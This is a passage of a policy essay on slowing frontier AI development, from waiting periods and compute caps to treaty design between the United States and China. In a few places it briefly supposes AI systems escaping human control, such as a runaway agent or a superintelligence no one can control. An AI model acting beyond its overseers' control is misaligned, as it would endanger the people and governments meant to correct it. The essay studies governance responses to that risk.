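The waiting period has a modest effect because the company continues its research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose the new model would double the speed of research and the previous one raises it by 80 per cent. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research as it could have done in 108 days without AI, instead of 120. Each late model also delays its successor, which is presumably why the later milestones slip further.

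The training delay has less effect still because Anthropic's other research goes on. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A law that covered only "significantly" more capable models would probably delay development less. All his figures for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges.

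The starting forecast also matters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They moved their forecasts earlier after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times.

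The model also assumes that computing power grows along a fixed path, and that AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, improves by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress. That is roughly the distance between an average researcher and the best of several hundred. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model in which one part of this judgement, knowing whether a good test result has any real value, improves by only half a standard deviation a year. The automation of nearly all white-collar work then moves from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is several times the effect of the proposed waiting period.

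If the estimates are about right, a 60–90-day wait would fit within the four months that the United States could lose in the example, at least until AI research was fully automated. By the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, the wait might have delayed the United States by five months, which would fit within the limit only if at least 20 per cent of that delay passed to China. Anthropic's 14-day wait would fit easily.

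None of this comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, as Gould and Bostock point out. The cap on computing might provide a year, but with a six-month lead the United States could accept that only if two-thirds of the delay passed on to its rivals. Otherwise it would need a lead of 14 months. Amodei's plan therefore depends heavily on the tight export controls he supports. Anthropic expects tighter controls and an end to copying to give a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be enough for a year's delay unless the lead were near the lower end of that range.

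Governments could choose stronger measures than Amodei's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), suggest letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They would also reserve perhaps 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, with companies required to publish the code and results of that research. Lifland, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), judges caps on computing for AI research to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while the effect of a waiting period builds up over time.

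### Whether a slower leader slows the follower

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) focus on this dependence in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capability into a part built with domestic chips, talent and data and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

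An American slowdown would leave China fewer new ideas to steal and weaker models to distil, but smuggled chips would be just as useful to it as before. So only China's dependence on new American models and methods counts towards the share of the slowdown passed on to it.

Good evidence, including the congressional findings about fraudulent accounts, shows that Chinese developers distil American models. How much they gain is less clear, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* questions whether it matters as much as Anthropic suggests. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says that developers use distilled data mostly to give a model a cheap start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese companies could also hire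 domestic experts to write the early training data, though this would be slower and more expensive. If this is right, losing access to better American models would raise China's costs without delaying it much.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a more efficient training technique helps a follower catch up only if it helps companies with few chips more than companies with many. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold. Distillation may help followers more, because the leader has no better model to copy, but many other advances would not.

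The release of GLM-5.3 suggests weaker dependence on American models. Its developer, Z.ai, came close behind Mythos Preview in hacking even though that model was not publicly available. Z.ai could, however, have learned from other American models in the meantime.

Nobody has measured the share of a delay that would pass on, so the 40 per cent in the example is an assumption. The share also depends on the rule. If a waiting period covered only the developer's own use of a new model, the developer could still sell the model to customers at once. A Chinese company with access could then use it for AI research before the developer could. To avoid this, a government could apply the wait to outside users as well, or delay the release.

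### Safety that uses little or none of the lead

Many safety rules slow development far less than a waiting period would. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as California's SB 53. He put the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities at about $25 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more that training GPT-6 would cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent of training costs. He allowed another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

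Alexander started from a tenfold American advantage in computing, which a 2 per cent cost would reduce to about 9.8 times. He equated the full advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, the loss would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander's figures are rough, and both the computing ratio and the lead may be smaller than he assumed. But even if the rules cost ten times as much as he estimated, they would shorten the lead by only weeks. Chip exports matter far more in his account. He cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China. He also suggests that safety rules could lengthen the lead, since protecting American models from theft keeps China from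 getting them.

His argument does not apply to every rule. He thinks China's best chance is in applying AI in factories, schools and weapons, so he worries more about laws that burden businesses that use AI. He also accepts that future safety rules might slow American developers substantially. Amodei's waiting period is closer to those safety rules.

Developers could also free up computing for safety research by using less of it to serve customers, rather than less to develop new capabilities. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and finds that it does not change when new capabilities arrive. If AI development at full speed would have a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, making this shift early reduces the chance to 51 per cent in Gan's main example. A starting chance of 25 per cent falls to 14 per cent. These figures depend on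 assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows, and the remaining risk is still enormous.

Avoiding setbacks may also offset some of the delay a rule causes. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a more careful pace avoided a month of such setbacks, a rule that delayed research by five months would cause a net delay of only four. The country as a whole is less certain to save that month, because OpenAI's rivals could keep working while OpenAI recovered.

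### How much the lead is worth

People who resist slowing down because of China can accept most of these estimates and still object that the risk of being wrong is too great. If Washington thinks it leads by six months but really leads by four, a five-month delay that doesn't slow China at all puts China a month ahead. If AI is by then improving itself quickly, the United States might never catch up. Someone who believes this would want to keep a large part of the lead in reserve. Keeping five months of a six-month lead in reserve allows a delay of only one month.

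Senator Ted Cruz has argued that any killer robots should be American rather than Chinese. Sullivan rejected the distinction and warned that each country might skip safety measures to beat the other. The two men are worried about different dangers. A larger American lead helps if the main danger is what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, but it gives little protection against an American system that nobody can control. Parrack adds that a lead China could steal overnight isn't worth much, and that a slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security.

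Others doubt that a few months' lead in models makes much difference. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances matter too. He sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of them.

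China's priorities give this view some support. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services rather than build artificial general intelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than frontier capability, partly because they lack resources. In that competition, the number of AI systems a country can run may matter more than how good its best one is. Parrack calculates that if China put half its computing into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing as China left for everything else. The ratio would fall to about 13 if five rival American companies each matched the Chinese effort.

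If the lead matters this little, the United States doesn't need to keep any of it in reserve and can accept the five-month delay even if the delay doesn't slow China at all. But China's aims could change once its leaders saw AI research becoming automated, so a government that used up its whole lead would be relying on them to stay uninterested.

The AI Futures Project thinks America's lead over China matters but is far too short. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If the United States gave up four months of its lead, it could slow down for 40 months only if China were delayed by 90 per cent as long. America's advantage in chips might not last through a much longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China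 will make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls as poorly as it does now. Strict enforcement could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he says little about an agreement in his latest essay. Sullivan doubts that China is ready for a deal on the pace of AI, though he expects the two countries will eventually have to negotiate.

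## Agreements between states that can refuse or withdraw

If the United States and China negotiated a joint slowdown, no court could force either to sign it or keep to it. Such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying in than by leaving, given how the others would respond. The participation constraint applies to states as it does to companies, but a state's outside option improves as others join, because it can benefit from the safety they create without accepting the same limits.

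### Why large coalitions fall apart

Suppose twenty identical states could each restrain a dangerous activity. A state that does so loses 10, and every state, including itself, gains 3. A state acting alone would lose 10 and gain only 3, so none does. If all twenty restrained themselves, each would gain 60 and lose 10, leaving it 50 better off.

A coalition of four states can be stable. Each member receives 12 and contributes 10, a gain of 2. If one left, the other three would each be contributing 10 for a benefit of 9, so they would stop too, and the state that left would get nothing. But a fifth state has no reason to join, because it already receives 12 without contributing. If it joined, it would receive 15 and contribute 10, leaving it with 5.

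| Members | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | What an outsider would have after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 23 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | – | – |

Once four states have joined, any other state loses 7 by joining, which is the cost of restraint minus the benefit that state gets from its own restraint. The stable coalition therefore has four members and produces a total gain of 200, a fifth of what all twenty states could achieve.

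This is a simple version of a model by the economist Scott Barrett. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) found that a treaty can hold about 200 countries together only when they have little to gain from it. If each state's restraint gave every one of the twenty states 0.52 instead of 3, restraint would be worthwhile only if all of them took part. Any departure would end the treaty, so all would stay, and each would gain 0.4.

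The coalition of four depends on the other three really ceasing to restrain themselves if one leaves. Karp and Zhao (2006), in *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol*, point out that if members instead committed to a fixed amount of restraint, typically nobody would join. In the example, a member could then leave and get 9 instead of 2.

### Penalties and payments

A penalty of 7 on every outsider removes the advantage of staying out. With all twenty states in the treaty, one that left would get 57 from the others' restraint, lose 7 and have the same 50 as before. A slightly larger penalty would make leaving worse than staying, so the members would never have to impose it.

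The threat has to be believable, though, and trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* examines an exception, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer and bans trade in them with non-members. Members had a reason to carry out that threat, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, which was enough to make it comply.

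Sanctions also work only if enough members impose them. If each member's sanctions impose a loss of 0.5 on an outsider, at least fourteen members are needed to bring the total loss to 7. Everyone else will join a treaty once it passes that number, but a treaty that stalls below it will shrink back to four members. Governments might therefore do better to delay a treaty's start until enough of them have ratified it.

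Members can also pay others to join. The four could each pay a fifth state 1.75, or 7 in total, and each would gain 3 from its restraint. Dutta and Mateen (2025) find that a climate agreement without payments has at most three members. Payments from members to non-members raise that maximum to half of all countries, and full participation becomes possible if non-members can pay too. Barrett is more sceptical, because each payer would rather be paid. He argues that payments under the Montreal Protocol mostly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to fund cuts in poor ones.

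### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is the same however cleanly a product was made, unlike the EU's carbon border charge.

Without the tariff, his model is as discouraging as Barrett's. Each country counts only the climate damage it suffers, so the average carbon price is about 12 per cent of the efficient one. With ten identical countries acting alone, the price would be 10 per cent of the efficient one. Stable coalitions would have two or three members, and if the ten countries formed pairs, the price would rise only to 20 per cent.

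A fairly low tariff was enough to attract most countries at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne. At $100, participation collapsed under most of the tariffs he tried, which went up to 10 per cent. In the simplest version of his model, doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost of complying, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. A club can therefore enforce a moderate rule much more easily than a strict one.

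Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, extended the model over many periods and found that combining tariffs with cheaper clean technology could overcome this limit and support deep cuts. Neither was enough alone, because the cuts were too expensive with only tariffs, and countries would still leave the work to others with only cheaper technology. For an AI treaty, the equivalent of clean technology would be better tools for testing and securing models, which would make a strict rule cheaper to follow.

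A club may not need many members. In Iverson's *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024), a small first tier sets its own carbon price and threatens tariffs against any other country that does not charge a fixed fraction of it. First-tier countries then set a higher price than they otherwise would, because each increase also raises the price elsewhere. In the main result, the United States and the European Union form the first tier, and other countries charge 43 per cent of their price. Global emissions cuts reach 32 per cent of the efficient level, compared with 9 per cent under an ordinary club of the same two members and 7 per cent with no agreement.

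These figures depend on the model. Iverson revised his after correcting a calibration error, and the cuts fall to 16 per cent of the efficient level if the first tier can't discipline its own members. He also cites a study in which a larger core of America, the EU and China supported cuts of 68 per cent of that level. A two-tier AI treaty might impose strict rules on the leading countries and lighter ones elsewhere. That would be risky if developers could move to the second tier, so the lighter rules would suit countries that lack the chips to host frontier training.

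### What good compliance proves

States keep most of the treaties they sign, although few treaties specify any punishment for breaking them. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that enforcement matters little. They thought most violations came from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected events, and that openness, technical help and better ways of settling disputes worked better than sanctions.

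Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that a good compliance record may mean only that a treaty required little, because governments avoid signing treaties they expect to break. They imagine an orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes. A school official concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may just be playing easier music. They call the amount a treaty requires its depth, measured by how far members must depart from what they would have done without it.

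Deeper treaties need stronger punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In an example by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. If they agree to a cut of more than about 37 per cent, even permanent retaliation isn't enough.

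Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reply to Chayes and Chayes means that good compliance with easy promises is poor evidence that states would keep hard ones. They don't object to shallow treaties as such, and their argument doesn't prove that technical help is useless. Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

Barrett adds that both sides neglect withdrawal. A state can lawfully leave a treaty by giving notice, so a treaty that can't deter withdrawal can't enforce compliance either. A penalty large enough to keep a state from leaving should also deter open violations, since a violator can gain no more than it would by acting as a non-member. But a state that would never leave might still cheat secretly if inspectors were unlikely to catch it.

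### Depth, breadth and escape clauses

When members can punish outsiders only weakly, they have to choose between a strict treaty with few members and a more lenient one with many. Suppose the twenty states can restrain themselves partially, with costs and benefits in proportion, and members can impose a penalty of 2.1 on each outsider. A treaty requiring full restraint will still attract only four states. But a treaty requiring 30 per cent of full restraint costs each joiner a net 2.1, which the penalty just offsets, so all twenty can join. Together they achieve as much as six fully restrained states, and each gains 15.

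If the penalty is only 0.7, the broad treaty can require just 10 per cent restraint. That achieves as much as two fully restrained states, so the narrow treaty does more. Barrett favours breadth when spreading the work across more countries makes it cheaper, as with climate change. Breadth matters less for frontier AI, because most of the activity is in two countries. For some AI dangers, partial restraint may also achieve very little, for example if a treaty caps training just above the level at which models become dangerous.

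An escape clause can make a deep treaty easier to sign. Governments often don't know what compliance will cost. The United States objected to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, partly because its cost might turn out to be extremely high. Karp and Zhao propose letting members pay a fine instead of cutting emissions, with the proceeds shared among all members. They find that this can increase membership as well as reduce risk.

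Suppose the treaty between the twenty states sets a fine of 7.38. With twenty members, a state that pays it gets a twentieth back and loses 7.01, slightly more than the 7 it saves by not restraining itself. With nineteen members, it would get a nineteenth back and lose only 6.99, so every member would pay the fine and restraint would end. Each state knows that its leaving would end restraint, so all twenty stay. A state whose cost of restraint unexpectedly rose from 10 to 20 could pay the fine and remain a member.

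The margin here is tiny, and the proposal assumes that states will pay the fine. A government willing to break its promise of restraint may also refuse to pay. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* instead has countries pay into a common fund at the start and earn refunds by cutting emissions. A member that leaves forfeits its refunds, so nobody has to collect a fine from it.

Payments, like border charges, suit carbon better than dangerous AI. An AI treaty could instead let a member suspend a burdensome duty, such as a waiting period, for a fixed number of weeks. The member would have to explain why and keep admitting inspectors, so the others could check that it was not using the time to race ahead.

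### Public good or race

The example of the twenty states fits only some AI risks, such as ordinary cybercrime. If one country makes its models harder to use for such crime, people everywhere benefit a little, and each government would like the others to do the work.

| How the danger works | Example | Likely membership without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Each state's restraint helps everyone a little | Limiting AI tools for ordinary cybercrime | A few states |
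| One state can undo everyone's restraint | Publishing a model that helps novices make a pathogen | All or none |
| Each state fears falling behind | Automating AI research | Both rivals, if they trust each other |

Suppose restraint benefits the twenty states only if all of them take part. A state that left would lose its gain of 50, so full membership would be stable without any penalty. But a single government that doesn't believe in the danger can ruin the treaty, so the other nineteen would have good reason to pay it to join, or to threaten it.

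Whether governments race depends on what they think winning is worth. Suppose two rivals get 10 each if both hold back and 4 each if both race. If only one races, the other gets 0. When racing alone is worth 7, each prefers to hold back as long as it is at least 57 per cent sure that the other will. When racing alone is worth 12, each races whatever the other does. A government that expects to control the most powerful AI may put the value at 12. One that fears that nobody could control it would put the value much lower.

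A treaty between cautious rivals mainly has to reassure each state about the other, so inspections may help more than sanctions. If the rivals really want to win, the treaty also needs penalties. Governments may disagree about which situation they are in, and each has to consider the other's view.

Few countries lead in AI, which makes an agreement between them easier to sustain. Barrett explains that when two players expect to keep dealing with each other, the threat to stop cooperating can sustain full cooperation, even if they can renegotiate afterwards. That threat may not be enough with three or more players. It also works only if the victim can still respond. If the first country to automate AI research could gain a permanent advantage, its rival might be unable to retaliate later.

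### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate laws and the ability to enforce them. It might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

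Air travel works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it can't ground planes. The United States can ban a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet the agency's standards, and China and the EU have related policies. Most countries therefore have a strong commercial reason to meet those standards.

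Non-members would lose customers and supplies, much like countries outside a climate club. To overcome members' reluctance to impose sanctions, the proposal would let a country keep its certificate only if its own laws restricted trade with uncertified countries. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments agreed to stop it. Poorer countries could get help inspecting companies, and everyone would share safe AI technology.

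A country that withdrew would lose its certificate and the trade that came with it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left, others could follow. Suppose the two largest members can each impose a penalty of 4 on an outsider, and the other eighteen can together impose 3. A small state that left would lose almost 11, which is more than it would gain by leaving. If one of the large members left first, the small state would lose just under 7, which is less than it would gain.

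The import ban looks hard to apply. Barrett doubted that anyone could work out the emissions behind every traded good, and tracing the AI used in every supply chain would be no easier. A ban on AI services and on software that contains a foreign model would be more practical. Members also seem unlikely to cut off the United States. Britain, for example, already worries about losing American models and would probably not ban them just because the United States lacked a certificate. The scheme seems better suited to bringing in other countries once America and China have joined. It covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier to accept but leaves out systems that governments build for military and intelligence use.

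### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, propose a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft text. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit several open-weight models have already exceeded, and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

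The draft makes staying outside very unattractive. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. Countries that refuse to join face export controls and possibly economic sanctions. If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, members may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other members promise not to retaliate for such attacks.

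A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After leaving, it can still be attacked if it resumes dangerous work.

| | Certification of countries | Superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Adequate national regulation | No large training runs or dangerous research |
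| Treatment of non-members | Loss of trade in AI and possibly chips | Loss of chips, then sanctions, sabotage or attack |
| Cost of withdrawing | The same loss of trade | Surrender of chips, and possible attack |
| Enforcement | Members' own trade laws | Members, led by America and China |

Certification eases the participation constraint by making it more valuable to stay, while the superintelligence agreement does so mostly by making it less valuable to leave. The agreement is severe because it assumes that any country could cause human extinction by building one system, in which case a treaty that kept nearly every country in would still fail.

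The withdrawal clause is least reliable against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. A small state might surrender its chips because it could not resist, but either of these two could refuse, and attacking it would risk nuclear war. They also make up the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft depends instead on each country's intelligence services and on its fear of what the other would do.

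Harsh terms for leaving can also discourage countries from joining, because a government that thinks it might one day want to withdraw will be reluctant to promise its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest installing switches in each country's data centres that would let the other country shut the centres down permanently. This penalty would be much easier to carry out than an air strike, but each side would have to trust the other not to use the switch to win an unrelated dispute.

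Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they set out smaller steps towards it. They also warn that delay makes the task harder. They estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, so dangerous training would gradually become possible on smaller, less visible clusters. Once models can do much of AI research themselves, a treaty would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones.

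### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to work towards disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and did the same.

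The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's large membership is weaker evidence that states will accept strict limits than it appears, for the reason Downs and colleagues give. Most of the 191 members would probably never have built nuclear weapons, so keeping the promise required little of them. It required more of countries that had weapons or wanted them. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991. Ukraine joined in 1994 after giving up its claim to the Soviet weapons on its territory, in return for assurances from America, Britain and Russia about its borders. Russia's later invasions have probably made other governments less willing to give up a powerful capability in return for a promise.

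The inducements also had a drawback, because civilian nuclear help can teach a country things that are useful for building weapons. Trager and colleagues say some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the inspections, to learn technological secrets. AI inspectors and shared models could spread knowledge in the same way. Offering countries the use of supervised computing power would be safer than giving them models or training methods.

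Penalties for staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty weakened over time. India never joined, but in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their ban on trade with countries that don't accept full inspections, because it was too important a market and ally to exclude forever. An AI treaty would face the same pressure to make exceptions if a large economy refused to sign.

Withdrawal is the weakest point of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member can leave with three months' notice and keep what it has built. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had more than three years to respond before the test and failed to prevent it, and the Security Council sanctions that followed did not stop the programme. A state that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact might need only months to train a dangerous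 model, so before any member wants to leave, they would all have to agree on what happens to a departing state's chips.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still considered the steps important.

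On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

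This agreement is very shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Neither country has promised to slow down, test a particular model or admit an inspector. Both gain from a warning that a runaway AI agent is not a deliberate attack, so they would probably use the channel even if there were no penalty for staying silent. Their compliance would therefore be weak evidence that they would keep a promise to delay a model.

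The channel could still matter if each government would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so. Prompt, honest reports of embarrassing incidents would be some evidence of good faith, because the sender would lose something by making them. If either government is determined to win, better communication may prevent an accidental conflict but won't slow the race.

The two countries may find it easier to restrict others than themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that their presidents also agreed Iran must never acquire a nuclear weapon. Trager and colleagues think a similar common interest among nuclear powers made the International Atomic Energy Agency easier to govern. An AI equivalent would be a joint promise to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of open-weight models. That would require more of China, whose developers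 publish the leading open-weight models, so the United States would probably have to offer something in return, such as easier access to chips.
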